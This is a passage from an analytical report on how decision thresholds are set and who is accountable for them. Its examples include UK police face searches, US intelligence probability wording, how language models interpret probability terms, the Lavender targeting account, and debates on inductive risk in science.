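The differences return at thresholds outside the gap. At a threshold of 2,010, the false-positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. Chance could explain this difference, but the laboratory did find a significant difference by age. At 7,727, which is above the gap, the software found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. The Home Office called the new software "without bias" in its November 2026 announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*. That is true of the test results at a well-chosen threshold, but not of the software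 at every setting.

The gap may also be narrower in practice. Blurred pictures can lower the scores of true matches, and millions of extra photos will raise the score of the closest stranger. If the two ranges of scores then overlap, someone will again have to choose between missed suspects and false matches. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says the recommended settings are expected to be based on the laboratory's evidence and other sources. It leaves later changes to the national settings to the police "as a matter of operational policy", so forces that find the recommended threshold too strict could ask for a lower one, as they did in 2024.

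Cognitec says the police are using an old product. The database uses version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, and the current version is 5.9. Elke Oberg, a company spokesperson, said upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and "significantly minimized bias", according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. If so, the Home Office could have improved the scores without waiting for a new supplier, Idemia, whose software is due to be available to forces from 2027.

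### Thresholds for live cameras

Police also use live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. Mansfield's (2023) report for the laboratory, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, describes an earlier test of NEC's NeoFace software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police commissioned. NeoFace's default threshold is 0.6, which the Metropolitan Police used. Computer Weekly reported that the software falsely matched about one passer-by in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and about one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. A list ten times as long produced ten times as many false matches, so results from a small collection can't simply be applied to a database of 19 million.

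At a threshold of 0.6, the software was somewhat worse at recognising Black women on the watchlist, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Raising the threshold to 0.62 left one false positive in the test, and raising it to 0.64 left none. ID Tech Wire went too far in concluding that this completely eliminates the possibility of demographic bias. A test without false positives can't rule out rare ones among the much larger number of people who pass a camera, and a stricter threshold could still miss more people in one group than in another.

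NeoFace and Cognitec's software score matches on unrelated scales, so a threshold of 0.64 for NeoFace isn't necessarily more lenient than 0.80 for Cognitec's. The consequences of an error also depend on the type of search. A retrospective search, which uses a picture taken earlier, gives an operator time to study a list of possible matches, but a live alert can lead officers to stop someone in the street within moments. Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, took legal action against the Metropolitan Police after cameras wrongly identified him. He says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

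Thresholds for live facial recognition are sometimes public. A government table, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, lists a threshold of 0.64 for cameras at the Welsh port of Holyhead. Over three days and ten sailings, the system compared 2,038 faces with a watchlist of 1,942 and raised no alerts. If the software was NeoFace, even a threshold of 0.6 would have produced a false alert only about once in 15 deployments of that size, so the absence of alerts doesn't show that 0.64 was better. Readers can do this calculation because the table gives the threshold, the watchlist size and the number of faces.

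### How investigators used the results

The Home Office defends the national database by pointing to the checks that follow a search. It classifies the results as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator must compare the faces by eye, an investigating officer must check again, and both should look for other evidence before anyone acts. If these steps work, a low threshold mostly wastes time. According to the NPCC documents, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, although nobody knows how many people officers had questioned by mistake.

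When the Home Office published the test results, it asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used the system. The inspectorate reported in November 2026. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, quotes the inspectorate's finding that in some cases officers placed "excessive reliance on potential matches without carrying out sufficient checks", and describes these officers as treating matches as proof. The inspectorate also found that forces didn't always record their searches and had kept custody photos they should have deleted.

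These findings weaken the argument for a low threshold. That argument assumes a false match does little harm because somebody will catch it, but in some cases nobody checked properly. Missing records make the harm harder to measure, since the files may contain no trace of a person who became a suspect through a false match. The ICO's audits of five forces also found that they complied better with data protection law in live facial recognition than in retrospective searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

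UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% before the threshold briefly rose in 2024. The forces may have lowered the threshold further, submitted different pictures or counted the searches differently. An outsider can't tell which without knowing the threshold.

The phrase "possible match" is little help to investigators. It covers both a photo that barely passes the threshold and one that far exceeds it, and it has no range of percentages attached, unlike the probability words that intelligence agencies use. An officer who sees the phrase in three out of four searches may also forget that the person they are looking for is often not in the database.

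### The planned law

On 4 November 2026 the government announced a new law on police use of facial recognition. It would create an independent watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Police would have to follow a legal code of practice and use technologies that have passed independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), its response to a public consultation, adds that the watchdog would take over the work of existing oversight bodies and could monitor compliance and enforce standards.

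The announcement doesn't mention thresholds. One of its main promises, that police may use facial recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present, concerns live cameras and has no obvious application to searches of stored photos. The bias tests would apply to both, but their usefulness depends on the threshold tested. Idemia's software would pass at 3,500 but show a significant difference by age at 2,010. To be useful, the rule would have to require testing at the threshold police use, and retesting whenever they change it.

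In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but listed several gaps in them. His questions included who would judge whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, how national technical standards would emerge, and which safeguards would be in the law itself and which only in the code. The details should appear in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when Webster wrote on 17 November. A duty to test for bias would not by itself have changed the 2024 decision, because the police chiefs already had the laboratory's findings when they lowered the threshold.

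## Intelligence analysis: probability words and machine scores

The probability words in US intelligence reports correspond to defined percentage ranges, unlike the British police's "possible match". The idea goes back to 1951, when an analyst discovered that the people who had approved a phrase didn't agree on what it meant.

### "A serious possibility"

Sherman Kent sat on the board that produced National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments that US agencies write for senior officials. His *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) recounts that in March 1951 one estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent said 65%, which startled the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members,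 and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart of five phrases, each with a percentage and a margin. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "chances about even" meant 50%, give or take about 10. An earlier draft had 11 phrases, but Kent and Foster decided its distinctions were too fine for the evidence analysts usually had. They reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate.

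Other offices had their own scales. Photo interpreters wrote "possible" where Kent would have written "probable", and "probable" where Kent would have written "almost certain". A reader who didn't know which office a judgment came from could therefore misread it badly.

Some colleagues, whom Kent calls the "poets", thought the chart gave language a false precision. They also argued that many readers would ignore the definitions and take only a general impression from the text. Kent admitted this was true and deplored it. A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions, which suggests that some words needed a fixed scale more than others.

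### The current table

The agencies were slow to adopt common rules. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among those that used unexplained language about confidence. In 2004 Congress required evaluations of how well intelligence reports express uncertainty, and the first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later amendments. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies. Its table offers two sets of terms:

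| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

ODNI also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is. Confidence describes the basis for that judgment, including the amount and quality of the source material and how well the analyst understands the topic. An analyst who states a confidence level must keep it out of any sentence that gives a likelihood. A correct version takes two sentences:

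"The ship is likely carrying missile parts. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one source whose access we could not confirm."

The sentence "We have high confidence that the ship is likely to be carrying missile parts" would break the rule against combining a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. A hurried reader might think "high confidence" means the odds are better than "likely" implies.

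The percentages in the table aren't normally calculated. According to ODNI's explanation of its terms, reproduced in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021), the agencies don't derive their judgments from statistical analysis unless they say so.

Analysts are also under pressure to answer. ODNI tells them not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Kent recalls that analysts who called something impossible to estimate were asked, "what are you paid for, anyway?" Marking schemes that train language models to guess create a similar pressure, although an analyst can at least answer and add that the evidence is weak.

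### A score of 0.6 under two sets of cut-points

Suppose a well-calibrated program gives a score of 0.6 to the chance that a ship is carrying missile parts. If its developer used ODNI's cut-points, the screen shows "likely". If the developer used Kent's, the same evidence and score produce "chances about even" (comparable to ODNI's "roughly even chance"), because 0.6 is at the very top of that range.

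The choice matters if a naval commander boards every ship that the program labels "likely", "probable" or anything stronger. With ODNI's cut-points, boarding starts at 55%, which under the cost rule treats a needless boarding as about 1.2 times as bad as letting missile parts through. Kent's "probable" starts at 63%, which raises the ratio to about 1.7. The developer who picked the word list has in effect set the commander's threshold, perhaps without considering this use.

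Converting a score to a word also loses information. Under ODNI's table, a score that rises from 0.56 to 0.79 is still labeled "likely", but one that falls from 0.56 to 0.54 is labeled "roughly even chance".

Readers interpret probability words in their own ways. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists survey results in which the median reading was 70% for "likely" and 60% for "better than even". One response is to base the cut-points on how people read the words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this, using average readings of 35 common expressions to match a model's confidence to hedging phrases. That is sensible for the general public, but an intelligence officer who has learned ODNI's table may read the same phrases differently.

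A chatbot can also use words that aren't in ODNI's table. A contributor to The Cipher Brief proposed a new probability scale for analysts and asked ChatGPT to use it to rate the chance of a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine. ChatGPT answered "Possible (30–50%)". ODNI's table doesn't include "possible", and that range overlaps the table's ranges for both "unlikely" and "roughly even chance".

### How language models read probability words

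In the widest recent test, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to rate 11 expressions from 0 to 100, ten times each. The expressions included five of the seven terms in ODNI's first set. The researchers compared the ratings with averages from 20 studies of human readers.

The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but generally gave them higher numbers. "Possible" had the largest gap, averaging about 51 for the models and 37 for people. There was weak evidence that the upward shift was larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones.

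Petridis and colleagues infer that when a model calls side effects "unlikely", a patient will probably imagine a lower risk than the model meant. This holds only if the model means the same number by a word when writing it as when reading it. To test that, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number the word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number, and Claude Opus 4.5's was within 6.6. Llama 3 8B was off by an average of 27.7 points, a larger error than the 25 or so it would get by always answering 50.

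The inference therefore looks reasonable for the larger models. But a 4.5-point error is nearly half the width of ODNI's band for "roughly even chance", so even a good model could often pick the wrong word near a boundary.

Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent but didn't remove the upward shift. It also led GPT-5.4 nano to rate "impossible" sometimes at 50% and at least once at 90%.

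The test presented words on their own, but analysts read them in sentences about real events. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier research in which models gave the same word a higher probability when it was attached to a statement they treated as true. The effect was much smaller in people. A model summarising a source's report could therefore overstate the source's confidence in a claim because the model already treats that claim as true.

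### Two ships with the same score

Even with perfect wording, a single score can't convey both likelihood and strength of evidence. Suppose the program scores a ship by the share of similar ships that carried missile parts. For ship A, inspectors have searched only ten similar ships and found parts on six. For ship B, they have searched 1,000 and found parts on 600. Both ships score 0.6 and get the label "likely".

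Inspectors then search ten more ships of each kind and find nothing. Ship A's score falls to 6 out of 20, or 30%, which is "unlikely". Ship B's falls to 600 out of 1,010, or 59%, which is still "likely". New evidence could change the first estimate much more easily than the second, but nobody could have known that from the number 0.6.

Good calibration doesn't solve this, because 60% of the ships of each kind can turn out to carry parts. Moving the score towards 0.5 when the evidence is thin doesn't help either, because a score of 0.6 could then mean strong evidence for a 60% chance, or thin evidence that pointed to 80% before the adjustment.

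If the commander has to decide immediately, he or she needs only the 0.6 to apply the cost rule. If there is a day to spare, one more inspection could easily change the decision about ship A but would hardly affect the decision about ship B. The commander therefore needs a separate statement about the evidence.

Counting past cases wouldn't be enough to support that statement. Ten reports may all repeat one informant, who may be lying. ODNI asks analysts to consider a source's access and motives and the possibility of deception. Kent mentions that military attachés graded source and content separately, using codes such as A-2 or C-3, where the letter rates the source and the number rates the content.

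### Lavender

The most disputed public account of a threshold in military intelligence is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation that +972 Magazine published with Local Call, its Hebrew-language sister site. It describes a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. The report relies on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024), who spoke anonymously.

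According to the investigation, Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Anyone at or above a threshold became a potential target. Officers reportedly lowered the threshold on days when they wanted more targets. In the first weeks of the war, the system marked as many as 37,000 people.

The officers also said that a check of a sample of several hundred of the people marked found that about 90% were correctly identified. If the threshold had stayed constant, that rate would mean about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. But suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict threshold marked 30,000 people and was right about 90% of them, and a lower one added 7,000 people and was right about 60% of those. Then 3,000 + 2,800 = 5,800 people would be wrongly marked, or about 16% of the total. Continuing to quote 90% after the threshold was lowered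 would understate the errors.

The figure also depends on who counts as a militant. One source said the definition was sometimes so broad that the system picked out police officers and civil defence workers. As with sepsis, a broader definition can raise measured accuracy without changing any scores.

The strength of the evidence may have changed too. Abraham discusses a 2021 book that the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 wrote under a pen name. The book gives changing phones every few months and moving house often as examples of suspicious behaviour. It is not known whether Lavender relied on these signs during the war. If it did, they would have been much weaker evidence once a large part of the population had fled their homes, but the scores alone wouldn't have shown this.

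In the passage quoted by Longreads (2024), a source said staff acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds checking each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Such a check can catch a woman marked by mistake but not a man wrongly marked as a militant. If the account is right, this check offered less protection than the checks that some British police officers skipped after a face match.

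The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts independently examine each target. The two sides disagree about whether the system made predictions and about how officers used it.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the public has no record of the threshold's values or of how officers chose the sample behind the 90%, and nobody has published a count of people killed because of a wrong score. The Guardian also reported the officers' accounts, but according to Fortune (2024), +972 had shared them with the newspaper, so this wasn't independent confirmation. Several insiders describing the same practice is still serious evidence, though it supports the general account better than it supports an exact error rate.

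### Rules for AI-assisted analysis

A recent American case shows how a chatbot's answer can gain authority without any probability word. Lillis and Cohen (2026) report in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that in the spring of 2026 an intelligence report claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces planned to intercept it. According to the extract from their CNN story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked into the report. They found that an analyst at a special operations command had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

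The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that CNN relied on anonymous sources and couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying. A commentary on the story, Brittiney V's *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (2026), adds that the analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. If so, the format would have suggested to readers that somebody had checked the claim.

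The main public rules are in ODNI's directive *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect in January 2025 and has since been amended. Staff remain responsible for any analysis or decision they derive from AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject its findings. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Agencies can omit the label if security, operations or the protection of sources prevents it. Where relevant, AI systems must let staff follow Directive 203, including its rules on likelihood and confidence.

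These rules largely leave open how to convert a machine's score into a probability word. The directive's policy section sets no cutoffs for machine scores, and agencies don't have to tell recipients how well calibrated a model is. The directive makes staff accountable as a group but doesn't require a report to name the analyst who accepted the machine's answer. Most of it doesn't apply to free, unmodified public chatbots if staff use them lawfully and on the same terms as the public. The public doesn't know which chatbot misidentified the ship's cargo, or whether the directive covered an analyst at a military command.

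Federal News Network reports that a separate ODNI standard from December 2024 governs how analysts cite open-source and commercial information, including AI-powered services. A citation helps a reader trace a claim to its source, but the reader still needs to know how likely the claim is and how good the evidence is.

Agencies are applying these rules while trying to adopt AI quickly. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that "we simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (quoted in DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). In *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay on the CIA's website, naval intelligence analyst Edmondson warns that digital platforms that reward speed and easily readable output can make it harder for analysts to hold back.

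Secrecy makes it hard to tell how well the rules work. The directive requires regular audits of AI systems and a register of models, but the register is for the agencies' own use, and they only have to show the audits to their own staff. Agencies also don't appear to have published any tests of whether their AI tools use the terms in Directive 203 correctly. They could release some figures without exposing any sources, such as how many of the judgments they called "likely" in a given year came true, with separate totals for reports that used AI.

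## Who is accountable for a stated certainty

A developer can seemingly avoid decisions about thresholds by delivering the score without a word like "likely" or "match" and letting the buyer set the threshold. If that works, the developer is accountable only for the quality of the estimate. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can avoid such decisions in this way, and most of their arguments apply to AI developers too.

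### Can a developer decline to choose?

The best-known argument that they can't comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Others had pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study, but a critic can reply that those choices come before the science starts. Rudner places the value judgment inside the scientific method itself:

1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
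2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so scientists make ethical judgments as part of their work.

Rudner compares testing a drug for a lethal dose of a poison with testing a batch of belt buckles for defects. Anyone would want to be much surer about the drug. How sure the tester should be depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If passing a poisonous batch is 999 times as bad as destroying a good one, the tester should pass the drug only when the chance that it is safe exceeds 99.9%. If passing a bad batch of buckles is four times as bad as scrapping a good one, the threshold is 80%.

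In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejects the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The same probability that the batch is free of live virus could be high enough for the monkeys and too low for the children, so a scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe will give one of them the wrong answer. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it denies the vet a vaccine that is good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

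Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He didn't explain what scientists are doing when they report a probability, and he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view.

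For software the objection is easy to picture. Before a vendor releases a model, somebody has to decide that its probabilities are accurate enough. The cost rule shows how much hangs on that decision. Write q for the true probability and t for the user's threshold. A misstated probability does harm only when it puts a case on the wrong side of t, and the average harm is then

(C_FP + C_FN) × |q − t|

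where C_FP and C_FN are again the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Suppose a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so that t is 5%. If the true risk is 6% and the model gives 4%, the average harm is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, a fifth of the cost of one false alarm. If the true risk is 25% and the model gives 4%, it is 20 × 0.20 = 4.

Rudner is right that somebody has to judge how accurate is accurate enough. But as long as the errors in the scores are small, that judgment matters much less than the choice of threshold, and this favours Jeffrey's view. A developer who delivers well-calibrated scores leaves most of the weighing of errors to the user.

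### Values inside the score

Jeffrey's division of labour assumes that the probability itself is free of such judgments. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, disputes this. She takes the term "inductive risk" from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who used it for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. She argues that scientists run this risk long before they accept or reject one.

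Her main case is a 1978 Dow Chemical study in which researchers gave rats dioxins for two years and then looked for tumours in their livers. Pathologists reread the liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and each reading gave different tumour counts. In the 1990 reading, seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist who calls borderline slides cancerous makes dioxins look more dangerous, which protects the public but may cost industry money. Calling them harmless has the opposite effect. Hiding the doses from the pathologists wouldn't fully prevent bias, because the higher doses left other damage that an expert could see.

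The number of rats also mattered, because with 50 at each dose the study couldn't detect a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred. A regulator who later took a risk estimate from the published curve would have been relying on all these decisions. The Epic alarm depends in the same way on its definition of sepsis, which determines what the score measures.

Douglas also objects to leaving the consequences to whoever uses the result, because people act on what scientists tell them. Excusing scientists from thinking about foreseeable errors would exempt them from a responsibility everyone else has.

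Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, finds the same thing in classifier training. Developers often tell the training software how bad each kind of error is, and different choices produce different models from the same data. For a bank's credit model, they have to decide whether rejecting a good customer is worse than accepting a bad one, which depends on how much risk the bank wants to take.

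This can hide a threshold inside what looks like an estimate. Suppose a developer counts each miss four times during training. For a case with true probability p, a model that fits the data perfectly will then produce the score

s = 4p / (4p + 1 − p)

A case with a true probability of 20% gets a score of 0.5. If the software flags everything above 0.5, its real threshold is 20%, which is correct for someone who considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm. But a user who reads the score as a probability will think the risk is 50%. And a hospital that also considers a miss four times as bad may adjust for this itself by lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2. The alarm will then sound at a true risk of about 6%, as if a miss were 16 times as bad. The developer and the hospital have both adjusted for the same harm, and neither can see the other's adjustment.

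Karaca agrees only partly with Douglas. He argues that measuring how often a model's predictions are right on test data involves no social values, but deciding whether that accuracy is good enough for a particular use does. To that extent he agrees with Jeffrey.

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, makes a similar case about software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. He discusses *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which the state's supreme court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing even though the company kept its method secret. Designing such a system involves trade-offs that no amount of data can settle, including some about fairness. For example, suppose half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend. In both groups, the label "high risk" is right 60% of the time and is applied to 60% of those who reoffend. Yet it is wrongly applied to 40% of the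 people in group A who would not have reoffended, and to 10% of those in group B. Somebody has to decide whether to make these two rates equal and, if so, which of the other equalities to give up.

### What critics have answered

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson argues that values enter the inferences of machine-learning programs as well as their data and uses. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, a preprint from December 2025, considers some of this reasoning too quick. He looks at an early neural network for reading handwritten digits. Its designers used their knowledge of shapes to restrict what the network could learn, with the aim of making it accurate. They trained it on squared error for convenience, because the training method couldn't use a simple count of mistakes. Sterkenburg concludes that designers have both kinds of reason, accuracy and convenience, and that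 it helps to distinguish them. He leaves aside inductive risk, which he notes philosophers generally regard as the strongest argument for the opposing view.

Henschen (2021) maintains in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Douglas and others have failed to refute Jeffrey. *A consequence oriented critique of the argument from inductive risk* (2025) objects that scientists are badly placed to weigh social consequences, and that decisions become skewed when scientists and policymakers both try to weigh them. The hospital whose alarm sounded at 6% is an example. Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) add in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* that thresholds based on social values are no less arbitrary than thresholds based on evidence alone. They have a point, given that experienced clinicians wanted thresholds from 5% to 40% for the same ovarian tumour model. Still, a surgeon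 who says that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless operation gives colleagues and patients a judgement they can dispute, which a cut-off that came with the software does not.

Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by examining the form in which they must report their results. Developers are often in the same position. If a program must print one of seven probability words, it can't report 0.6 itself, so somebody has to decide which word to use for 0.6.

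A developer can therefore let someone else set the threshold, and often should, but letting someone else choose the target definition, the error penalties used in training or the wording gives the buyer a different product.

### The cases side by side

Four questions help show who should be held accountable for a threshold. The last row is based on the Israeli officers' account of Lavender, which the military disputes.

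| Case | Who set the threshold | Who knew the error rates | Who could change it | Who bore the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot saying "I don't know" | Often nobody deliberately; training and prompts produced it | The developer, from its own tests | The developer by retraining; the deployer, loosely, by prompting | Users, and anyone affected by what users did next |
| Epic sepsis alarm | The hospital, guided by Epic | Epic, on its own data; the hospital only if it ran a local test | The hospital | Patients with missed sepsis; staff answering false alarms |
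| Credit refusal | The lender | The agency and lender for defaults; hardly anyone for wrongful refusals | The lender | The lender for defaults; refused applicants who would have repaid |
| UK police face search | The National Police Chiefs' Council | The laboratory, the Home Office and police chiefs | The same council | People with custody photos; victims of suspects the search missed |
| US intelligence wording | The intelligence director's office for the words; a developer where software picks the word | Nobody, on the public record | The same office or developer | Commanders, and people they acted against |
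| Lavender | Intelligence officers | Officers who saw the sample check | Intelligence officers | People in Gaza |

The people in the last column almost never appear in the other three. When a threshold's errors do affect the people who set it, one kind affects them more than the other. A lender notices every default but never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. In 2024, British police forces complained about the leads they had lost, while a stranger whose photo came up by mistake may not have known. If nobody intervenes, whoever sets a threshold will tend to move it so that its errors fall more on other people.

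A fair test of responsibility has to use the first three columns together. Someone who chose a threshold, knew what it did and could have changed it has no excuse, but someone who meets only one of these conditions may have a good one. Not knowing what the threshold did is a weak excuse, though, if a few weeks of testing would have shown it.

### Developer, deployer or both

A strong reason to hold the developer accountable for everything is that it usually knows the most. For chatbots, this position is close to right. The company chooses the rewards, sees the test results and is normally the only one that can retrain the model, while a user asking about a child's medicine can't test anything.

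Making the developer liable works badly when the right threshold depends on the local consequences of errors. A developer who pays compensation for each missed case of sepsis, and nothing for needless alerts, will treat the cost of a false alarm as close to zero. The cost rule then gives a threshold close to zero, so the alarm sounds for nearly every patient. This would protect the developer but leave nurses to deal with the needless alerts.

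Holding the deployer fully accountable fits the British police case well, because the police chiefs chose the threshold knowing about the bias and the software company seems to have had no say. It fits the Epic case less well. A hospital that bought the first version of the model couldn't retrain it and had to run its own study to learn how often the alarm was right, and few hospitals have researchers like Michigan's. If buyers were fully accountable, vendors would also have less reason to look for faults in their products or disclose them.

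The remaining position is that the developer and the deployer each answer for the part of the system they controlled. The developer answers for the score, including what it was trained to predict and any weighting of errors built into it. The deployer answers for the threshold and for what staff do when a case crosses it. This is the most defensible of the three positions because it holds each party responsible for what it can change.

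Dividing accountability between the developer and the deployer leaves a gap. At a threshold of 0.2, alarms from the invented model at the beginning of this report were right 53% of the time, but only about 9% of the time where true cases were rare. Even with so many false alarms, the developer could truthfully say that the scores were calibrated where it tested them, and the deployer could truthfully say that 0.2 was correct given how it weighed false alarms against missed cases. To close the gap, the developer must also be accountable for stating which population the scores were calibrated on, and the deployer for checking whether its own population is similar.

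A person who has been harmed shouldn't have to work out which layer failed. OQ went to SCHUFA and was told that the bank had made the decision. The simplest remedy is for the deployer to answer first, since the person dealt with it, and then recover what it can from the developer. American lenders already have to give reasons for refusing credit, even when someone else produced the score.

An error is not always somebody's fault. A perfectly calibrated score of 80% is wrong one time in five, so a single wrong "match" proves little about the people who built or configured the system. They are responsible for the rate of errors. But the people harmed by expected errors have done nothing wrong either. A surgeon who operates whenever the chance of cancer is at least 10%, for example, accepts in advance up to nine needless operations for each cancer treated. This is a good argument for compensating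 the people harmed without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless.

### The default that nobody changes

Vendors often suggest a threshold and buyers often keep it, as the two Houston emergency departments did with Epic's recommended threshold of 6. The vendor can then say the hospital was free to choose another number, and the hospital can say it followed the vendor's advice.

A vendor that knows most customers will keep its default threshold has in effect chosen the threshold for them. The hospital shares the blame because it could have changed the setting. How the blame divides should depend on what the vendor supplied. If the vendor gave the hospital error rates at a range of thresholds, from places with similar patients, the hospital can be asked to defend its decision to keep the default. If the vendor supplied only the default, the hospital had no real basis for choosing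 another threshold.

By the same reasoning, the volunteers behind scikit-learn aren't to blame for its fixed cut-off of 0.5, since they can't know whether a programmer is sorting tumours or holiday photos. A company that sells hospitals a product for a single purpose has far less excuse.

One rule might be to run the alarm silently for a few months, show the hospital how each threshold would have performed on its own patients, and then require a named person to approve one. Several American hospital systems have already run the Epic model silently for research, so this is practical, at least for large ones. It might work better than shipping software that doesn't start until somebody enters a threshold. That would make the choice visible, but a busy administrator would probably copy the threshold other hospitals use.

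### The reviewer who never saw the threshold

Organisations often defend a low threshold by saying that a person checks every result. When something goes wrong, that person is the obvious one to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this pattern to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the people who built it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

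A threshold can create a crumple zone even if the reviewer's job description stays the same. Suppose a reviewer of the invented model's output catches nine in ten false alarms. At a threshold of 0.5, the model raises 20 false alarms and the reviewer misses 2. If a manager lowers the threshold to 0.2, the model raises 140, and the reviewer, working just as carefully, misses 14. The reviewer also has three times as many cases to check. If the extra work lowers the catch rate to eight in ten, the reviewer misses 28. An inquiry that looked only at the reviewer's record would find 14 times as many mistakes as before and might well recommend more training.

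The reviewer may not know that the threshold has moved, and so may give each case too little attention. British police officers who look at a "possible match" are in a similar position, because the current threshold is secret.

Reviewers do control the check itself. The officers whom the police inspectorate found treating possible matches as proof had skipped a step they knew about. The analyst whose chatbot misidentified a ship's cargo could have looked for a second source. It is fair to hold reviewers responsible for checking if they knew roughly how often the label was wrong, had enough time for each case and could overrule the system without penalty. If any of these conditions was missing, the inquiry should start with whoever was supposed to provide it. According to the officers who described Lavender, for example, 20 seconds per target left no time for a proper check.

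### What EU law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act comes close to the layered position. It places most duties on the "provider", roughly the developer, and some on the deployer. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An annex lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring of individuals and several kinds of police work. AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, can also count as high-risk.

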